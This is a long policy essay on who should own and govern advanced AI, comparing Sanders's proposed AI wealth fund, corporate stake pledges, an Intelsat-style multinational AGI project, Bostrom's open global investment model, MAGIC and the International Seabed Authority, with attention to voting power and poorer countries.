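| Sanders: half of every large AI company | $7 trillion | $1,029 | A federal commission |
| Altman: 5% of six companies | $800 billion | $118 | A government-run fund |
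| OpenAI's 5% alone, at a valuation of $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $6 | A government-run fund |
| Anthropic's 5%, at $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $11 | A company that Anthropic owns |

Anthropic might give the money to nonprofits or directly to "specific populations", such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. But the people it helps would have no right to the money and no vote on who gets it, since Anthropic owns the fund.

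Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that companies give shares directly to the public. The next day he promised one of his own SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" in 2027. The gift would be worth about $10.7 billion, based on 73 million children and a price of $146 a share, according to CNN's *Elon Musk says he will give a SpaceX share*. That is roughly half a per cent of SpaceX. According to Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026), Trump said the shares would come through Trump Accounts, a new federal savings scheme for children, but neither he nor Musk explained how. Giving each child one share would be a rare case of strictly equal distribution. But if the children can eventually sell their shares, large investors may end up with them, as could happen with tradable shares of computing power.

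### What the Trump administration has bought

The Trump administration already owns shares in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest holding is in the chipmaker Intel, where the government acquired a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion in August 2025 without taking a board seat. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, it holds a "golden share", which lets it veto some decisions. A government's control over a company therefore need not match the income it receives from its shares.

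In June, Trump talked about giving Americans "pieces" of AI companies. Time magazine later asked him about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As of July, Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the administration. On 23 November, Trump said he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. In early December, Semafor reported that he was considering the idea again.

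Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public shareholding but criticise the administration for building its portfolio with little public debate. They see the main question as whether people will get a meaningful say in how a few companies change work and public life. A dividend cannot provide that, even if the government divides it equally. A citizen who receives $1,029 from Sanders's fund would have no more formal power over OpenAI than one who receives $118 from Altman's, because neither would vote any shares.

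The Sanders bill would give citizens an indirect voice, because they elect the politicians who choose the commissioners. Of the five rights, the commission would gain a large part of management, exclusion and alienation, and Congress would decide how much of the income each person received. People could not sell their part of the fund when they were short of money, so the fund would protect the public's stake better than handing out shares would.

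### Does humanity's knowledge give the public a claim?

Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the libertarian think tank Cato, objects that funds like Alaska's and Norway's invest revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders answers that AI is also a public resource, because developers made it from humanity's books, songs, code, research and conversations. His summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, quotes Altman himself as saying that models learned from the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity". LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that the public deserves to co-own the companies because their models would be worthless without its data.

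The models would also be worthless without chips or engineers. Game theorists have a standard method, the Shapley value, for dividing what several contributors produce together. It credits each contributor with the average value that it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could join. When all of them are indispensable, only the last to join adds anything. Each of *n* contributors is last in 1/*n* of the orders, so each is credited with 1/*n* of the total.

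If ownership is split equally between two contributors, humanity's data and everything the companies supply, the public deserves 50%, which is Sanders's figure. If data, chips and engineering count separately, the public's share falls to a third, and adding electricity reduces it to a quarter. The argument therefore supports giving the public a share but doesn't determine how large that share should be.

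It may also support too many claims. A drug company relies on centuries of published chemistry, and few people conclude that it owes the public half its shares. Defenders can reply that a drug company does not copy millions of works whole or sell a product that competes with their authors, but that is an argument for paying authors. The writers whose books Meta took from Magabala Books have a stronger claim than someone who has never published, and an equal dividend would treat them alike. Copying is also a weak reason to take half of a company that makes chips or warehouse robots.

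A better case for public shareholding rests on the power AI companies have over people. Their decisions about jobs and safety affect everyone, including people whose writing was never used to train their models. On Pettit's view, people need some power to hold the companies to account, and shareholder votes could provide it. Anderson's view separately supports payments to shareholders, since people who lose their wages to AI still need enough money to live as equals.

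Regulation and ordinary taxes could serve both purposes without public ownership. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for income support through taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. But shares rise in value before a company makes any taxable profit, and they can let a public representative join discussions before the company makes a decision.

### Would investors stay?

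Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026) calls the tax a seizure of property. The payment is yearly, not monthly as the headline says. The Center Square reports predictions that the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push work abroad.

A surprise tax on existing shares cannot undo past investment, but the levy on new shares would do more to discourage investment. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for a data centre. The fund gets an equal number free and so keeps its half of the company. If the company's total value rises by *G*, including the new cash, the fund gains *G*/2. The older private shareholders benefit only if the other *G*/2 is more than the new investors' $10 billion, so the data centre must add over $20 billion to the company's value. Without the levy, anything over $10 billion would be enough.

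Companies could avoid the levy by borrowing or by spending their profits, but young companies often have no profits and lenders consider them risky. Congress could drop the levy and let the fund buy new shares at the market price. If the fund bought none, its 50% stake in a company would shrink to 25% after the company doubled its number of shares.

The $200 million threshold creates another problem. A start-up with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. If the second start-up were worth $4 billion, its owners would lose about $2 billion by crossing the threshold. They might hold back sales, or sell the company to a larger one that had already paid, which would concentrate the industry further. A tax that rose gradually with size would remove this incentive.

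The bill tries to stop companies from moving abroad to avoid it. For instance, it would treat a relocated company as American if its shareholders from before the move still held more than half of it, unless it did substantial business in its new country. But the United States would struggle to collect shares from a company whose founders had set it up elsewhere. Established developers would find it harder to leave because their staff, customers and data centres are in America. A 5% stake would also give them much less reason to go, and OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed stakes of that size.

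### When the regulator is also an owner

The federal government buys AI systems, investigates the companies that make them and can restrict their models. DeHaven compares a government that also owns shares in these companies to a referee with a stake in the teams. The government might go easy on companies it has invested in or favour them over competitors when awarding contracts.

Officials would have a lot at stake in a fund this large. A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 1% would cost the fund $70 billion and reduce its 5% payout by $3.5 billion a year, or about $10 a person. Many people would gladly give up $10 a year for safer AI, but a minister or legislator looking for money might consider only the $70 billion loss.

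Defenders can reply that the government already gains when companies do well, because it taxes their profits at 21%. The bill also allows the fund's directors to put public safety ahead of returns, which ordinary directors may find harder. This could improve safety decisions inside the companies, but regulators would then have to judge decisions that the government's own directors had approved. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping the regulators' budgets and appointments separate from the fund, and by letting outsiders challenge favourable treatment in court.

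### Half the votes in every boardroom

The commission could also come to serve the politicians who appointed it. A party that held the presidency, the Senate and the House would write every list of candidates and make every choice. It could give only four of the seven seats to its own members, but that would be a majority. In recent years, the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. A president who could dismiss commissioners at will might control half the votes in every large American AI developer, chipmaker and data-centre operator.

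That would be a greater concentration of power than the one Sanders wants to end. The companies now compete with one another, and some can refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's. Davidson and colleagues warn that a head of government could use AI to seize power, and this danger would be more pressing if that leader could also replace the directors who might object.

The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, adds that the fund's directors would sit on the boards of competing companies and pursue the same goals at each. American antitrust law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the directors, but coordination would be hard to prove because they would all have the same instructions.

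The bill contains some protections. Commissioners must sell any AI shares and may not work for an AI company for five years after they leave. The commission must publish every vote at least quarterly. These rules are stricter than those for the shares the administration already holds. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* quotes Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says that portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. Publishing votes would help people notice abuse by Sanders's commission, but they would still need a court or an election to stop it.

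### Norway's 10% limit

Norway has a simpler protection against political capture. Its main sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil and gas revenue, holds $2.2 trillion but buys shares only abroad, and it may generally own no more than 10% of the voting shares in any one company. The fund can vote and publicly criticise a company's management, but it cannot run the company, so politicians would gain little by controlling the fund.

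The same limit would make Sanders's fund much smaller. If half of the covered companies is worth $7 trillion, 10% is worth $1.4 trillion. A 5% payout would be $70 billion, or $206 a person instead of $1,029. The fund would then need other shareholders' support to block a decision.

Congress could keep the larger payout by limiting votes instead of ownership. The fund might own half of each company but vote only a tenth of the shares. The rest of its shares would carry no vote, like Amazon's shares in Anthropic. This would leave founders and private investors in control, which would defeat much of Sanders's purpose. Alternatively, Congress could divide the public's votes among five bodies whose members are chosen in different ways, perhaps by lot for one of them. Each body would have 10% of each company's votes. Together they could block a harmful decision, but a president who captured one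 would not control the others.

Norway also spreads its money over thousands of companies in many industries, while Sanders's fund would depend on one industry, which is riskier. The government's Intel shares, for example, fell in value from as much as $61 billion to roughly $41 billion in a few weeks. A good reason to accept some of that risk is that, if AI companies grow rich by replacing workers, a fund full of their shares pays most when people most need the money. If AI disappoints, the payments will be small, but more people will still have their jobs.

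### Americans and everyone else

The bill's findings say that AI comes from the knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity". But the fund would benefit only people in the United States, about 4% of the world's population. A Māori speaker whose recordings helped train Whisper or a Kenyan novelist would get nothing, while an American who had contributed nothing could get $1,000. The same $350 billion split among all 8.2 billion people would be about $43 each, which would mean far more to the poorest of them than $1,000 does to most Americans.

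Sanders could answer that Congress is responsible to Americans, who provide the courts, roads and power grids these companies use. This is a fair argument for taxing the companies in America, but it differs from the argument about collective knowledge. Congress could respect both arguments by reserving part of the payout for other countries.

Voting power is harder to share between countries than money. A frontier developer's decision can put people everywhere at risk, yet under the bill only American officials would choose the commissioners. Other governments could tax these companies' sales to their citizens, but few could demand half the shares of a company based in California.

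## An AI project owned by many countries

Governments that cannot claim shares in California's AI companies could own an AI developer together. The most detailed design for such a project is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. Intelsat's members owned it and used its services, and it had almost no competitors for more than a decade.

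### How Intelsat divided investment, use and votes

The United States led in satellites and could have built the network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States worked with other countries because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. The first members signed an interim agreement in 1964.

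The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gave each member ownership in proportion to what it paid towards an estimated cost of $200 million, and votes in the same proportion. Negotiators based these shares on expected use, which they estimated from telephone traffic. The United States got 61%, the European members together got 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together got 8.5%.

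The United States had enough votes to decide ordinary matters alone. On 14 important ones, such as the budget and the type of satellite, supporters needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together could supply only 8.5 points, so the United States needed some European support. But if members had not agreed on some of these matters within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not prevent it. New members reduced the existing members' quotas, but together they could hold no more than 17%, which kept the American quota just above half. COMSAT also managed the system.

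In return, the United States promised to later negotiate a permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) set each member's investment in proportion to its use, so a country that accounted for a tenth of all use paid a tenth of the capital and owned a tenth of the system. Every customer paid the same rate for the same kind of service. The investment rule is close to Ostrom's second design principle, under which members' contributions match what they receive.

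Each state had one vote in an assembly, which could amend the treaty but otherwise mostly gave its views on policy. A Board of Governors made the main business decisions, with votes weighted by use. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors. The United States could therefore prevent a two-thirds vote, but it needed three other governors to vote with it to be sure of blocking a decision.

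### How the members sold Intelsat

Competition weakened the case for a shared monopoly. In 1984 President Reagan decided that the United States should allow rivals to Intelsat, and in 1988 a private company, PanAmSat, began launching satellites for a global system. Fibre-optic cables took over many telephone calls from satellites. *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker, 2005) reports that the new companies objected that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often exempt from taxes. Many of Intelsat's owners also regulated the markets that its rivals wanted to enter. Intelsat's managers found that decisions among so many governments took too long.

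In July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda, and its members received shares in proportion to their investment. Four private investors bought the company in January 2005. The members had used the right of alienation, one of the five rights, and the states that depended on the satellites lost their votes over them.

The members left behind a small organisation, ITSO, to make sure that Intelsat still served every country without discrimination. ITSO has 149 member states but little power, because the company it supervises funds it. According to ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025), Intelsat paid much less than their agreement required. ITSO went to arbitration in 2019, but Intelsat's bankruptcy prevented a final ruling. This is only ITSO's account of the dispute, though nobody disputes that the company is ITSO's source of funding.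 Another satellite company, SES, has since bought Intelsat, so ITSO now has to oversee SES instead (ITSO, 2026). In February 2026, ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones* described possible changes to the agreement, all of which would need SES's consent.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) adapts this model to AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The note says it is work in progress and that many of its details are probably wrong. It includes them to give readers something concrete to criticise.

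The project would have nine founders. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but would not be a founder, in the hope that China might join later. Other governments and very large companies could become members by buying shares.

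| Holder | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally by country and half by population | Unclear |
| Buyers among other countries, companies and individuals | 23%, on sale in stages | Countries only |

The project would own the models but hire one or more existing companies to build them. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Members would promise not to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train any model without the project's approval. A large European gigafactory, once complete, would need more than nine months to reach that limit, so most public computing would be unaffected. xAI's data centres, as they stood in January 2026, could exceed it in about a month.

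Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they respected the same limit and did not attack members, including by hacking. These countries would receive a share of the profits, restricted access to the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from trade in AI and its products.

Forethought thinks the United States might agree because the project would share its costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. American allies could also threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that chipmakers need. Forethought concedes that such threats are far from current policy, and they might become plausible only if governments believed AGI was close. A treaty would at least bind the American government, unlike Leicht's contracts between middle powers and AI companies.

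### Who could pass or block a decision

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. It could also block any decision, because the other holders have only 48% between them.

Major decisions, including releasing a model's weights, choosing which laboratory to hire, setting limits on the AI's values and amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes. The founders together have 67%, which is just enough. If the eight smaller founders held equal stakes of 1.875% each, losing any one of them would leave 65.1%, and the United States would have to find support among countries that had bought shares. The United States could block any major decision alone. The eight smaller founders have 15% between them, so to block one by vote they would all have to agree and find allies with more than 18% of the shares.

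This assumes that every share carries a vote. Companies' shares would not, and unsold shares presumably would not either. The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The next table shows how this changes the American position if the two-thirds rule counts only voting shares.

| Shares that can vote | American share of the votes | Further shares the United States needs for two thirds |
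|---|---|---|
| All 100% | 52.0% | 14.7% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' 67% | 77.6% | None |

On the project's first day, with none of the 23% sold, the United States would already have two thirds of the votes. It would keep that two-thirds majority as long as at least 22% of all shares could not vote.

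The proposal's main text protects against this by also requiring six of the nine founders to agree to a major decision. The United States would therefore need the support of five others, and any four founders could block the decision. But the draft treaty at the end of the same note omits this requirement, so if governments signed it, the United States could amend the treaty by itself on the first day. Intelsat's interim rule was safer because it required support beyond the largest member's votes. The United States could not meet that requirement alone, however few other members had joined.

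### Guarding against the leading country

Votes protect the other members only if the United States respects the result. Forethought therefore adds physical and technical safeguards. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and give every founder part of the key, so that unlocking the weights would require the agreement of six of the nine founders.

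Splitting the key works well for a model in storage, but a model that is answering questions has to be unlocked somewhere, at least inside the chips. A government that seized a working data centre might be able to copy the model there. Half of the machines would also be on US territory, where American soldiers could reach a switch before a foreign leader used it.

The AI itself could be a safeguard. The draft treaty proposes that the AI's instructions should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. This resembles the proposal for law-following AI and has the same weakness, which is that nobody can yet guarantee what a model will do.

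Finally, the treaty would be temporary. Members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Waiting helped the allies at Intelsat, because the American lead in satellites shrank and they obtained better terms in 1973. But waiting could hurt them with AGI, because the American lead may grow if AI speeds up its own development, and they would then be renegotiating when they had least to offer. They would do better to settle the permanent voting rules at the start, while the United States still needs their chips and machines.

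### Buying shares instead of signing a treaty

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies and letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. Each company's host country would regulate it but promise not to nationalise it, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. That promise would rule out a levy like the one in Sanders's bill for a national wealth fund.

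Bostrom suggests that shares might come in three classes with equal rights to profit but very different numbers of votes. His vote counts are illustrative, and the table adds an invented company with 1,000 shares.

| Class | Votes per share | Who might hold it | Shares in the example | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Anyone in the world | 900 | 90% | 7.6% |
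| B | 10 | Citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI | 90 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 1,000 | Founders and other key parties from those countries | 10 | 1% | 84.7% |

In this example, the public could own nine tenths of the company and have almost no influence over it. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely too, and that a limit of perhaps 20% could stop any one country from buying too much. But the share classes would let the founders decide how widely to spread the votes.

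Bostrom prefers this model because it relies on well-established property rights, would spread ownership and control widely, and has a realistic chance of being adopted. It could also start quickly, because company law and stock markets already exist and courts have long experience of protecting shareholders. If AGI is only a few years away, governments may not have time to negotiate a treaty, build an organisation and raise the money. AI companies would also resist a government takeover more than a share offering. A few months before Bostrom's paper, Forethought had argued that treaties can be quick too, since Intelsat's founders signed their interim agreement only two years after Congress passed its law. But the United States was far ahead at the time, and its allies had little to bargain with.

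Bostrom also expects shareholding to make governments behave better. Politicians and wealthy investors with money in the company would oppose seizing it, and a rival country with a stake in its success would have less reason to sabotage it. As a last resort, the company could put a lock in its data centres that stopped the machines unless enough countries kept sending coded messages. If nine countries sent messages and at least four were needed, any six could stop the machines by withholding theirs. This lock is harder to defeat than an ordinary off switch, because cutting the cable would also block the messages and stop the machines.

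Rich people and countries would own most of the shares. Bostrom answers that a project owned by the American government would be even more unequal, since it would exclude about 96% of the world's population. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership around the world scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, and an American project that belonged equally to all Americans would score 0.96.

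An Intelsat for AGI would do better on the measure, though he does not apply it to one. If every government divided its profits equally among its citizens, Forethought's shares would score about 0.85 even if a handful of investors bought all of the 23% on sale. The score would fall to about 0.6 if countries outside the founding group bought those shares in proportion to their populations. Both figures cover only income, and the United States would still have most of the votes.

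Part of Bostrom's model came closer to reality in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public, though its founders kept just over half of the general shareholder vote. But owning shares would not have let anyone abroad use Anthropic's newest models when the US government barred foreign nationals from them in June. Intelsat's members, by contrast, were guaranteed service as well as a return on their investment.

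### A single laboratory for the world

The idea of a joint project with a monopoly predates both of these designs. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (October 2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an institution that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work in a secure facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and would have to prove these safe before building stronger ones. *Taking control* (2023) combined the same institution with a worldwide cap on computing power.

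Hausenloy and colleagues suggested making it illegal for anyone else to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a thousandth of Forethought's, and it would have prevented the Swiss universities from training the larger Apertus model, which took nearly seven times that many operations. They also expected the limit to be lowered over time, as better methods made it possible to build dangerous models with less computing. A ban strict enough to be safe would therefore also end most attempts to build public models outside the project.

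MAGIC would be open to every country and would share its benefits fairly among those that signed. But the proposal contains no voting rules, so it doesn't settle who would decide what was safe or fair. It also doesn't address how to persuade governments to accept the ban. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) partly addresses these omissions by proposing a United Nations body with a general assembly, an executive council and a commission on fairness. Christoph expects the body to take five to seven years to become fully operational, the kind of delay that worries Bostrom.

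### What happened to the common heritage of mankind

None of these projects would belong to people simply because they are human, as the deep seabed does, at least in law. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that countries with advanced technology would divide the ocean floor among themselves. He proposed treating the part beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Governments did so in 1982 when they adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which forbids any state to claim that part of the seabed and gives all rights in its minerals to "mankind as a whole". The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf.

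The Authority was to license mining companies, collect payments from them and share the money fairly, with particular attention to developing countries. It was also to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. Anyone who applied for a site had to describe two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority would keep one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Because applicants did not know which site they would lose, they had no reason to offer a bad one. If the Enterprise could not buy the technology it needed elsewhere, miners had to sell it theirs on fair terms. The Convention also limited production to protect countries with mines on land.

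The Reagan administration refused to sign the Convention, and other industrial countries also objected to its mining rules. A 1994 agreement on carrying out the Convention rewrote those rules, removing the compulsory sale of technology and the limits on production. Governments no longer had to pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and the Enterprise could begin mining only through joint ventures with other companies.

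The agreement also divided power in the Authority's 36-member Council among groups of states. A majority of any one group can block a substantive decision. One group consists of four large consumers or importers of the minerals, so three countries can block a decision. The developing countries have a group with the same power. The agreement reserved a Council seat for the United States, but the US Senate has never approved the Convention, so the United States is not a member.

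By the end of 2025, nobody had begun commercial mining under the Authority, so it had no mining royalties to share. It had issued about 30 exploration contracts to companies and governments, which provide survey data and train scientists from developing countries in return. Some of the reserved sites have gone to companies sponsored by developing countries, but the company that Nauru sponsors belongs to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences under a 1980 American law, and The Metals Company applied for permission to mine under that law instead of through the Authority.

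This history is discouraging for proposals to declare AGI the property of humanity. Developing countries won ownership on paper, but they still depended on the few countries that could reach the minerals, and those countries obtained easier terms by staying out. AI has one advantage as a source of shared income. Companies already sell it, so countries given a fixed share of an operating business, such as Forethought's 10%, would not have to wait 30 years for an industry to begin. But a state that stayed outside an AGI project could do much more damage to it than an unlicensed miner does to the Authority, so the project would have to win over the leading countries or be able to stop them.

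### One project or several rivals

A joint project is meant to prevent one country from controlling AGI, but it would put the most capable AI in one organisation and outlaw its competitors. Forethought lists this concentration of power among its main doubts about the idea, especially compared with well-regulated private companies.

Whether a joint project is safer than several rival developers depends largely on whether the rivals could restrain one that fell into the wrong hands. Suppose there are three independent developers, each with a 10% chance of coming under the control of a would-be dictator, and that a joint project, with its switches and divided keys, has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of the three developers is captured is about 27%, while the chance that all three are is 0.1%. The three rivals are therefore far more dangerous than the joint project if one captured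 developer can quickly overpower everybody else, but far safer if the other developers can stop it.

In one possible outcome of AGI described in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. In that world, a monopoly would remove the protection that rivalry provides and gain little in return. The case for a joint project is strongest if one developer is likely to pull far ahead anyway, because control by nine governments would then replace control by one government or company. With a monopoly, the project could also slow down without losing a race, whereas rivals would need an agreement to do so.

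Intelsat offers only limited reassurance, because its customers could eventually turn to regional satellites, private companies or cables, and that competition forced its prices down. The AGI project would forbid such alternatives, and a member that left would still face exclusion from AI trade if it trained a large model of its own. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to use models from several suppliers for critical systems, which would be impossible if everyone's strongest AI came from one source.

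The project could reduce these dangers while keeping its limit on training. It could hire two or three companies to build separate models, which Forethought's plan allows. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though more sites would be harder to secure. The ban on rivals could also expire after a few years unless two thirds of the members, not counting the largest, voted to renew it.

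### Where poor countries would stand

Each design treats poor countries differently, and the most generous promises often come with the weakest means of enforcing them.

| Design | Say in decisions | Income | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat after 1973 | One vote in the assembly; small members could share a seat on the board | In proportion to use and investment | Same rates as everyone |
| Forethought's project | Perhaps none unless they buy shares | Part of the 10% | Restricted, while in good standing |
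| Bostrom's companies | Only through shares they can afford | Only through shares they can afford | Whatever companies and their host governments permit |
| MAGIC | Open membership, no voting rules | A fair share for signatories | Results that the project judges safe |
| Seabed Authority | One vote in the assembly; a blocking group in the Council | A fair share of royalties, so far nothing | Reserved sites, which need expensive equipment |

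In Forethought's project, a country of 56 million people, about as many as Kenya has, would receive roughly 0.06% of the shares if every country were in good standing. Per person, that is about a 140th of the American stake, though the shares would be free and the United States would have to pay for its own. Because half of the 10% is split equally among countries, Tuvalu, with some 10,000 people, would get more per person than the United States, while India would get less per person than Kenya.

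For countries outside the project, dependence on its members would matter more than money. The members would decide which outsiders were in good standing, and a country that lost that status would lose its income, its access to the models and its trade in AI products all at once. It could not easily switch to its own computers, because only members could buy chips as good as the H100. In Pettit's terms, the members would dominate such a country even if they never used this power. An independent court that heard appeals would reduce the danger, and so would a rule that the country kept its income until the court decided.

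Bostrom suggests that wealth funds, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest. But those people would have no right to the shares, and many poor countries have little money to put into a wealth fund.

Joining the project outright would also be expensive. Its board would consist of countries with more than 1% of the investment, and Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that price, a seat would cost more than $10 billion. To include countries that can't afford this, the project could copy a rule from Intelsat's permanent treaty. Any five small members from the same region could ask for a joint seat on Intelsat's board, however little they had invested, up to a limit of five joint seats.
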